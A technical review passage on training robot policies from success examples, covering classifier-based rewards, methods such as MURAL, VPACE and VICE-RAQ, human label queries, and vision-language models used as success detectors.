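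They also tested the lifting discriminators throughout training on demonstrations that neither had been trained on. GAIL's discriminator classified fewer and fewer of these as successes, while it still accepted its own training demonstrations. With η = 0.5, the new discriminator accepted 100% of both the training and the unseen demonstrations and rejected nearly all known failures. This is direct evidence of the predicted mechanism in a task judged from images.

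A further test deliberately surrounded the banana with 5-centimetre cubes in the demonstrations and with blocks measuring 4 by 4 by 8 centimetres during the policy's practice. The discriminator could tell demonstrations from practice by the shape of these irrelevant objects alone, but the new loss still outperformed the ordinary one.

### Switching off a reward in unfamiliar states

Xu and Denil use the same loss to train D, the second classifier that switches off a reward model's output in unfamiliar states. The labelled states are D's positive examples. The policy's states are again a mixture, because only some of them resemble the labelled data. If training labelled them all as unfamiliar, D would learn to reject even ordinary states and withhold reward that the policy had earned.

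In the lifting task, the unprotected reward model kept giving reward after the arm had dropped the banana, because the gripper had moved out of the camera's view. In stacking, the policy learned to hide all the objects from the camera. The protected reward dropped as soon as either happened. Policies trained with it did about as well in lifting as policies trained with the true reward, and they also learned to stack. Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models did not produce these results. In the walking task, the ensemble helped at first, but the policy later got worse because it had reached states where none of the models was reliable.

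### When nothing short of success earns a reward

A classifier can also be a poor reward even when it scores every success correctly. If its scores are close to 0 everywhere else, the policy can't use them to tell whether it is getting closer to success. In a task where a simulated arm had to pick up a ball and raise it to a fixed point, Li and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier's reward was flat almost everywhere and rose abruptly near the goal.

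Mixup, the blending of images and labels that Singh and colleagues added to VICE, smooths the classifier's boundary between success and failure. If the input is a position, an equal blend of a mug at 0 centimetres and a mug at 30 centimetres is a mug at 15 centimetres, with the label 0.5 if one example is a success and the other a failure. Blending two photographs gives an image of two faint mugs, one in each place, which a camera would not record. Mixup on images therefore encourages the classifier's output to change smoothly, but doesn't teach it what partial progress looks like. Mixup can mislead even with positions, because the point halfway between a start and a goal may lie behind a wall.

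In MURAL, the method by Li and colleagues, the slope of the score comes from uncertainty. For each state, MURAL fits the classifier twice, once with the state labelled "success" and once with it labelled "failure". The first fit gives a probability p₁ that the state is a success, and the second gives a probability p₀ that it is a failure. The score is p₁/(p₁ + p₀). If little of the existing data is relevant to the state, both fits can accommodate the added label, and the score is close to 0.5. If the data include many similar failures, the first fit still gives success a low probability, and the score is low.

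When every state has a separate score, the best fit is simply a proportion. Suppose G success examples show the state and the policy has visited it N times. Adding one success gives p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), and adding one failure gives p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). The denominators cancel, so the score is

(G + 1) / (N + G + 2).

| Success examples G | Visits N | p₁ | p₀ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
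| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 98 | 1/99 | 1 | 1/100 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 6/7 |

Unseen states score higher than states the policy has often visited without success, so the policy can leave a dead end in a maze. A neural network generalizes between nearby states, so unvisited states close to the success examples score higher than unvisited states elsewhere.

The formula does not correct for successes labelled as failures. The five examples score 6/7 before the policy reaches them but only 6/107, or about 0.06, after 100 successful visits. In practice, MURAL draws equal numbers from the two sets, typically 1,024 each. If all of them show the same successful state, the score is 1,025/2,050, which is again 0.5.

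Fitting a network twice for every state would be far too slow. In the pushing task it took about 21 seconds per state, or nearly six hours for each round of 1,000 practice steps. MURAL's single-step approximation relies on the same kind of meta-learning as the classifier by Xie and colleagues. It reduced the time to 0.009 seconds per state and 44 seconds per round, compared with 25 seconds per round for an ordinary classifier.

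Li and colleagues compared the methods on two mazes, three tasks with a simulated Sawyer arm, a four-legged robot in a maze and a robotic hand moving an object. Each task had 150 success examples. The classifiers received coordinates and joint positions instead of images, and for the hand only the object's position, so nuisances such as lighting could not affect them. Li and colleagues tried VICE both with and without mixup. Over five runs per task, MURAL still learned faster than VICE and often reached a higher success rate.

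The comparison also included a hand-made reward based on straight-line distance to the goal. MURAL did as well or better on every task. The reason is clearest in the spiral maze, where the walls make straight-line distance misleading. Another method learned how many steps separate two states and was given the true goal state. MURAL generally learned faster than this method too. Both comparisons used distances between exact states, so they don't show how MURAL would do against a distance between image embeddings.

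Part of MURAL's advantage over VICE comes from exploration alone. When the researchers divided a maze into 256 cells and shuffled their coordinates, so that neighbouring cells no longer had similar ones, MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, while VICE did much worse. But MURAL learned better in the original maze, where it could also use closeness to the examples.

### Predicting success later on

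Recursive classification of examples, Eysenbach and colleagues' alternative to VICE, uses a classifier to predict later success. In the current state s, the policy chooses actions a for which the classifier's output C(s, a) is high.

The quantity that carries information backwards is the ratio w = C/(1 − C). Training gives each success example the label 1 and the weight 1 − γ, where γ discounts later steps. For each recorded movement, the algorithm looks up the ratio w′ at the next step and uses

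label γw′ / (1 + γw′), with weight 1 + γw′.

If γ is 0.9 and the next step's ratio is 0.5, the label is 0.45/1.45 = 0.31. A classifier that outputs 0.31 has a ratio of 0.45, which is 0.9 times the next step's ratio. The step before that has a ratio of 0.405. The ratio therefore falls by 10% for every step between the robot and success, whatever the intermediate images look like.

The method is less crude than labelling everything the policy does as a failure, because policy states that don't lead to success get a label near 0 and those on the way to success get a higher one. The policy's own successes still lower the score, however. If the robot stays on the goal after reaching it, and successes make up a share u of the recorded states, the ideal ratio at the goal is 1/u. This corresponds to a score of 1/(1 + u), the same as for an ordinary discriminator. As u rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the ratio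 at the goal falls from 2 to 1.25, and the ratio one step before it falls from 1.8 to 1.13. Both shrink by the same factor, so the policy's preferences do not change.

A lamp would still cause errors here if it distinguished the examples from the policy's successes. The policy's goal state would match no example, so its ratio would fall to 0, and so would the ratio of every state leading to it.

In Eysenbach and colleagues' tests, recursive classification also outperformed positive-unlabelled reward learning and classifiers frozen before reinforcement learning. In one image-based reaching task, the object's size changed between attempts, so the robot could never reproduce a success example exactly, but it still learned the task. But the classifier's outputs were not accurate probabilities, so they are better suited to choosing actions than to deciding whether a task is done.

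The closest competitor was SQIL, which has no success classifier either. It learns the value of each action as ordinary reinforcement learning does, with a reward of 1 for success examples and 0 for every state the policy visits, so it also mislabels the policy's successes. With equal numbers of success examples and policy states, the average reward for a success is 1/(1 + u), which is still above the 0 for failures.

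Later results cast doubt on the gap between recursive classification and SQIL. In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) noticed that the original comparison had used a modified SQIL and had given only recursive classification n-step returns, which estimate an action's value from several recorded steps at once. When the researchers ran the original code without this difference in returns, the two methods performed almost identically. Standard SQIL, which uses squared errors, did better than both on average. The special labels and weights may therefore matter less than learning values directly from the examples.

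### Adding easier tasks and limiting values

A method that learns only from finished states gives the robot little guidance on the long sequence of movements needed to reach them. Ablett and colleagues let the robot also practise simple auxiliary tasks, such as reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing, each defined by its own success examples. A scheduler switches between these tasks and the main one during an attempt, and every policy learns from all the recorded movements. A robot that has practised grasping is more likely to produce a successful stack by chance.

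This variety of experience made another error worse. The value estimates for unfamiliar states sometimes rose above those of the success examples, so the policy sought out states such as holding both blocks at once or almost inserting the wrong block. The estimated values had become exploitable in the same way as a classifier's false positives. Since no state should be worth more than success, the researchers added the penalty

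λ [max(Q − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q, 0)²],

where Q is the estimated value of an action, Q_max the average value of the success examples, Q_min the lowest possible value and λ the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10, an action valued at 11 when success is worth 8 incurs a penalty of 10 × 3² = 90. An action valued between the limits incurs none.

The researchers tested the combination, called VPACE, on 19 simulated tasks, with 200 success examples for each main or auxiliary task. It learned faster and more reliably than SQIL, recursive classification and a discriminator method closely related to VICE. Its advantage was greatest on long tasks, such as unstacking and restacking two blocks, or inserting a block into a slot with less than a millimetre of clearance. Without the penalty, performance on several block tasks rose and then fell. The penalty made no difference with a simulated Sawyer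 arm, where the tasks were simpler.

Ablett and colleagues also replaced SQIL's fixed rewards in the full system with a VICE-like discriminator. This version took longer but eventually performed about as well, so the auxiliary tasks and the penalty probably account for most of the improvement. In two of the hardest tasks, even the simulator's true success signal, combined with the same auxiliary tasks, never led to success at the main task. A correct reward helps little if the policy never reaches a state that earns it, whereas success examples show the learner valuable states before the robot has found any.

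On a real robot arm, VPACE learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while SQIL learned neither. Collecting 50 examples for each main and auxiliary task took less than a minute in total. But the robot read the position of the drawer or door from a printed marker, and none of the experiments used raw images as input, so they did not test the setting where a classifier is most exposed to irrelevant features. Reducing the number of examples from 200 to 100 made little difference in simulation, whereas 10 were clearly too few for the insertion task.

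### Sorting attempts by their outcome

Tsao and colleagues avoid the wrong labels by training their discriminator on attempts sorted by outcome. This turns Żołna and colleagues' diagnostic step into a training method, and also uses the successes that they discarded.

If a movement occurs at a given step in 40% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones, the discriminator's term in the reward is ln 4 = 1.39 before clipping and weighting. A movement that is equally common in both contributes 0. A finished task appears only in successful attempts, so it keeps the highest possible score however often the policy succeeds, whereas its score from VICE's discriminator would fall towards 0.5 as successes became more common.

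The comparison also changes what the discriminator learns. VICE and MURAL estimate whether a state looks like a finished task, while this discriminator estimates whether a movement tends to occur on the way to one. When the researchers used it to improve π₀, a large robot model that acts on images and instructions, training took about half as long as with the success signal alone. They also report a clear advantage over classifiers like VICE and MURAL, but the test is uneven because those methods receive only success examples and no information about how each attempt ended.

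## Asking people, or other models, for success labels

A classifier can learn from the policy's successes only if someone or something recognises them. Since a person cannot label every state, Singh and colleagues let the algorithm choose a few dozen and ask a person whether each one is a success. They call the basic method reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ).

1. The algorithm trains a classifier on a small set of labelled images.
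2. The policy practises for a fixed number of steps, with log p, the logarithm of the classifier's success probability, as its reward.
3. The algorithm goes through the states visited since the last query and picks the one with the highest success probability.
4. A person looks at that image and answers yes or no.
5. The algorithm adds the image and the answer to the training data, updates the classifier and returns to step 2.

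As in off-policy VICE, a "no" also lowers the reward for earlier visits to similar states.

### Which state to ask about

Many methods for choosing what to label look for the example whose label is least certain. They often measure uncertainty with the entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. The table compares three states that a policy might have visited since the last query.

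| Classifier output p | Reward log p | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.52 | −0.65 | 0.69 |
| 0.03 | −3.51 | 0.13 |

An entropy rule would select the second state for labeling, while RAQ selects the first. Suppose the first image shows a mug beside the coaster, with the gripper hiding the gap. It earns the highest reward of the three, so the policy will learn to return to it, and a "no" label removes that incentive. Labeling the second state would make the classifier more accurate near its boundary, but the policy would still learn to return to the first. Outputs of 0.97 and 0.03 also have equally low entropy, so an entropy rule gives them the same low priority, although only the first can attract the policy by mistake.

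Singh and colleagues tried the entropy rule, but it did not work very well. They point out that the classifier doesn't have to be right everywhere, as long as it gives no false positives that the policy can exploit. Successes are also rare in most tasks, so asking about uncertain states would mostly produce more examples of failure, which are already easy to get.

RAQ's rule overlooks successes with low scores. If the state scored 0.03 is a mug squarely on the coaster, with its handle turned in a direction that no example included, the algorithm will not request a label for it while other states score higher. The policy also gets little reward for returning to that state. Requesting labels for random states would not help much. If such overlooked successes made up 1% of the visited states, 25 random requests would have only a 22% chance of finding one.

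Some questions also become redundant once the policy succeeds regularly, because the top-scored states are likely to be near copies of the same success and each further "yes" adds little information.

### Combining queries with VICE

RAQ trains its classifier on very little of the robot's experience, because it ignores every state that nobody has labelled. VICE uses all of it by treating every visited state as a failure. VICE-RAQ combines the two by keeping VICE's training loop and adding RAQ's label queries. A "yes" adds the image to the success examples, while a "no" changes nothing because the state already counts as a failure.

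In RAQ, the person's answers therefore remove false positives and add successes. In VICE-RAQ, the policy negatives deal with false positives, and the answers add kinds of success that the original images don't show. If those images all show the mug's handle pointing right, a "yes" to a mug with its handle pointing left trains the classifier to accept that position too.

The approved image also stays in the replay buffer, still labeled "failure". Suppose there are 100 success examples, one of them a newly approved image, and 6,200 stored states. If training draws equally from both sets, the image makes up 1% of the successes drawn and 0.016% of the failures. Its ideal score is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.00016) = 0.98, so a single "yes" is enough for a high score despite the wrong label. But if 1% of the stored states look just like it, the ideal score drops to 0.5, and raising it again takes more answers.

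The new examples come from the robot's own practice, so they have the same lighting and clutter as the policy negatives. This probably helps too, because a classifier can no longer separate the positives from the negatives perfectly using a lamp that was on only in the person's photographs.

### What a few dozen answers achieved

On the real Sawyer arm, each task started with 80 success images. The algorithm queried for a success label every 250 steps for the mug and the book and every 500 steps for the cloth. The last four columns give success rates over ten trials.

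| Task | Steps | Questions | States labelled | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Classifier trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 6,200 | 25 | 0.40% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 25,000 | 50 | 0.20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 19,000 | 75 | 0.39% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Training took between 90 minutes and four hours, so the person had to answer a question every two and a half to five minutes. That is little work, but someone has to be available throughout.

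Answers alone were not enough for the book task, where the book could go into either of two slots, and policy negatives alone were not enough for the mug task. Combining them solved both tasks. However, ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as 69%, and these trials measure how reliable a finished policy is, not how often training produces a good one.

The simulated experiments are more informative about training, because Singh and colleagues ran each method five times. They supplied only ten success images per task, and the camera images were 48 by 48 pixels.

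| Simulated task | One question every | States labelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug to within 3 cm of its goal | 25,000 steps | 0.004% | VICE-RAQ and VICE succeeded in every run, RAQ in some |
| Opening a cabinet door by 45 degrees | 10,000 steps | 0.01% | VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100%, while some runs of VICE and RAQ failed |
| Lifting a tennis ball 20 cm above the table | 1,000 steps | 0.1% | VICE-RAQ did far better than the others, and VICE slightly better than RAQ |

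Singh and colleagues also trained policies on the simulator's own success signal, which amounts to a correct label for every state. On the door task, all but one of these runs failed completely, probably because this signal gives no guidance before the first success. The smoother reward from a classifier corrected with a few labels therefore worked better than a correct label for every state.

The results don't show how much the choice of questions contributed, because VICE-RAQ ended up with more success images than VICE. A fairer test would have given VICE the same number of extra photographs from the start. Singh and colleagues consider around 50 questions per training run too many to ignore. They suggest that better estimates of the classifier's uncertainty, or a classifier that reuses what it learns across tasks, could reduce the number.

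### Choosing the goal image during practice

People can also guide a robot that is rewarded by distance to a goal image. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) show a person the final states of several recent attempts, and the person picks the one closest to what they want. That image is the goal until the person is asked again, so nobody has to arrange the finished scene and photograph it.

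This kind of choice is informative even when every attempt has failed. Early in training, a person using RAQ may have to answer "no" repeatedly, but can still tell which of five failures came closest. As the robot improves, the goal moves closer to the finished task. The goal is always a state the robot has already reached, so the learned distance is based on some relevant data.

Hartikainen and colleagues measure this distance in time steps. Their network d takes two states from the same attempt, one visited at step i and the other at a later step j, and learns to predict how many steps lie between them by minimising

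½ (d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))².

For the states at steps 12 and 20, the target distance is 8 steps. The reward is the negative of the predicted distance to the goal, and the policy maximises the total reward over the whole attempt.

Simply moving to the state with the smallest predicted distance can go wrong, because the network learns only from pairs in which the robot reached the second state. Suppose a risky route takes two steps but usually leaves the robot stuck, while a safe route takes three. The predicted distance along the risky route is 2, no matter how rarely the route works. Adding up the distances over the attempt corrects this, because a stuck robot stays far from the goal and keeps losing reward.

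When a simulated robotic hand had to turn a valve, a policy that minimised only the next distance failed to learn, while one that minimised the sum of distances succeeded. Risk cannot explain this result, because the simulator was deterministic, and Hartikainen and colleagues say they do not fully understand it.

They also tested the method on a real hand with nine joints, training it to turn a valve by 180 degrees from images of 32 by 32 pixels. A person pressed a button to answer one question every 10,000 steps, ten in all, during the first four hours of an eight-hour run. The resulting policy performed similarly to one trained on a carefully designed true reward, and to one trained by VICE with 20 photographs of the turned valve.

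The method still uses one goal image at a time. The person picks the best image but doesn't indicate what is good about it, so the position of the fingers counts as part of the goal along with the position of the valve. This may do little harm when the fingers have to be near the valve to do the task, but it would matter if the task were to put a mug on a coaster.

### Letting a model choose the goal image

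*GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) replaces the person with a vision-language model, which compares images using a written instruction such as "open the drawer". Every 500 steps in the robot tasks, the algorithm takes five images from the latest attempt and asks the model whether each is closer to the goal than the best image so far. Images judged closer join a list of at most ten candidates.

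The model often makes mistakes, so the algorithm doesn't rely on a single comparison. It repeatedly pits candidates against each other and rates them with the Elo system from chess. If candidates i and j have ratings eᵢ and eⱼ, the expected score of candidate i is

Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((eⱼ − eᵢ)/C)),

and after a comparison with result Sᵢ, its rating changes by T(Sᵢ − Eᵢ). The constants C and T control how much a difference in ratings matters and how fast ratings change.

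With the usual chess settings, C = 400 and T = 32, and scores of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a candidate image rated 1,200 has an expected score of 0.76 against one rated 1,000. If the model wrongly prefers the weaker candidate once, the ratings change to 1,176 and 1,024, and the better image stays ahead. Occasional errors therefore have little effect. But if the model always prefers the image in which the gripper hides the gap, more comparisons will only move that image higher in the ranking.

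Every 5,000 steps, the top-rated image becomes the goal. The reward is the negative Euclidean distance from the current image to the goal in the 16-dimensional latent space of a variational autoencoder, much as in RIG. The autoencoder learns without labels from all the images the robot collects, so the model only has to compare a small share of them.

GoalLadder averaged a success rate of about 95% on two classic control problems and five simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. The best competing method, which trained a reward function on the same model's comparisons, reached about 45%, but it was given only as many comparisons as GoalLadder, which is fewer than it needs. On the robot tasks, GoalLadder used about 4,500 queries on average, which is more than most people would answer but feasible for a model.

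The results are good despite the failures of goal distances on object tasks, probably in part because the goal images come from the robot's own attempts. These images show the arm where it ends up just after the robot opens the drawer, so copying the arm's position helps with the task. Zakharov and Whiteson note that success has to be visible in a single image, and that visual similarity may be a poor guide to progress in other settings.

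### Asking a model for yes or no

A vision-language model can also label success directly. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) phrased the judgement as a question about a short video, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" They fine-tuned Flamingo, a 3-billion-parameter model, on human answers. One experiment used 101,789 recordings of a real robot arm inserting or removing gears of three sizes. They compared the fine-tuned model with conventional image classifiers that other researchers had trained separately for each of the six tasks.

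The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three gear sizes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%.

| Test videos | Inserting: separate classifiers | Inserting: Flamingo | Removing: separate classifiers | Removing: Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 98.5 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 84.2 |
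| Camera on the other side | 60.7 | 90.2 | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| Unfamiliar objects in view | 81.9 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 83.6 |

The first row overstates how accurate both methods are, because most of its videos were also in the training data. In the second row, moving the camera made the conventional classifiers almost useless for two of the three insertion tasks, while Flamingo lost only about five percentage points. A classifier trained for one fixed scene is accurate in that scene, but a model trained on millions of other images handles changes better.

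Before fine-tuning on human labels, however, Flamingo did little better than chance in a simulated household. After training on more than half a million labelled attempts, it reached 83.4% on familiar tasks but only 59.3% on new ones. Du and colleagues wrote that false positives and reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward) needed further study before anyone used such models as rewards.

*VLAW* uses a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in a way that limits this risk. For each of five groups of tasks, such as scooping peanuts into a bowl or drawing a circle, the robot made 50 real attempts per round, and the researchers labelled each one when they reset the scene. The policy then made 500 more attempts per group inside a world model. To avoid labelling these by hand, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on the human labels and used it to pick out the successes, which the policy then learned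 to imitate.

The researchers checked the labeller on 40 attempts they had judged by hand. The results below are for the model's plain yes-or-no answers.

| Human label | Model answered yes | Model answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

Eight of the 23 accepted attempts, or 35%, were failures, which the policy would have learned to imitate. *VLAW* therefore accepts an attempt only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which significantly reduced the number of false positives. A stricter threshold also tends to reject more successful attempts, but with 500 imagined attempts per group, the method can do without some of them.

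After two rounds, the average success rate on the real robot rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. Imitating only the successful real attempts raised it to 75.2%, so the imagined attempts helped even though the labeller was imperfect. The policy also had less chance to exploit the labeller than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because it imitated accepted attempts over two rounds instead of continually adjusting its behaviour to raise the labeller's score.

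### How good the models are now

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 independently collected sources to find out whether such judgements remain accurate across different robots and laboratories. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%. Models built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general-purpose models.

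Accuracy depended mainly on how visible success was. The models did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved to the right place, but none exceeded 60% when it depended on physical contact, as in assembly. HIL-SERL's small classifiers reached 95% or more on their own test images for similar work, but each was tested on one fixed scene, and the measure was more lenient. For inserting a memory module, ten recorded attempts with the actual module may therefore be more useful than a general model.

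The models also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, and longer reasoning did not fix this. Cropping the video to the region that determined the outcome raised the best model's score by about two percentage points.

Newer models do better on clear cases. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, fine-tuned an open model with 27 billion parameters to judge attempts from ten frames of the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras. The fine-tuned model reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on a familiar type of robot and took about a quarter of a second per judgement. On videos from laboratories not included in its robot training, it reached 78.2%, slightly below the original model's 79.4%. GPT-6 Astra, given only four frames, ranked these attempts slightly less accurately than RoboJev.

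In unfamiliar laboratories, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency of success also grew from 3 percentage points to 15. A threshold such as 0.8 may therefore be strict on one robot and lax on another, and someone has to label a few attempts on the new robot to find out which.

In the unfamiliar laboratories, giving RoboJev only the final frame lowered its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure) from 0.890 to 0.776. This matters for any reward computed from one image, because some outcomes are hard to judge without seeing what happened earlier.

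### What a person's label adds

A person who set the task knows what it is for. If the mug is on the coaster but upside down, the person can decide whether that counts, while a model has only the instruction and its general knowledge. Models also share training data and can share errors. Many of RoboJev's training labels came from other models. For 10,216 videos, Chen used the judgements of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol where both were confident and agreed. If both models misjudge the same kind of scene, this filter keeps the wrong labels.

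Labelling errors matter more in RAQ than average accuracy suggests, because the algorithm requests labels for the images that look most like success. Suppose only one in ten of these images shows a real success. If a labeller correctly labels 77% of both successes and failures, 73% of its "yes" answers would be wrong. For a person who is right 95% of the time, 32% would be wrong. A model biased towards "success" would do even worse, because it would confirm the false positives that the queries are meant to catch.

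People make mistakes too. In the simulated household studied by Du and colleagues, human raters disagreed so often that their balanced accuracy was only about 88%. Chen had one person label 200 robot videos from public collections, and that person marked 60 as successes, 75 as failures and 65 as ambiguous. RoboJev and several leading general models scored between 92% and 95% on these videos, but the test left out the ambiguous ones.

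The camera view often makes success hard to judge. With RAQ, a person may have to label a state from hundreds of steps earlier, after the robot has moved on, using only the stored image. That image may hide the gap between the mug and the coaster from both the person and a classifier. *VLAW*'s researchers labelled attempts while standing next to the robot, so they could walk round the table to check.

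In RAQ, a mistaken "yes" goes uncorrected until the person rejects a similar image. In VICE-RAQ, it adds a false example to the successes, but the policy's visits to that state are added as failures. If the false example is one of 100 successes and the policy spends 10% of its stored steps in that state, the ideal score falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1) = 0.09. The added failures protect less well if the algorithm keeps asking about the same view and the person keeps saying "yes".
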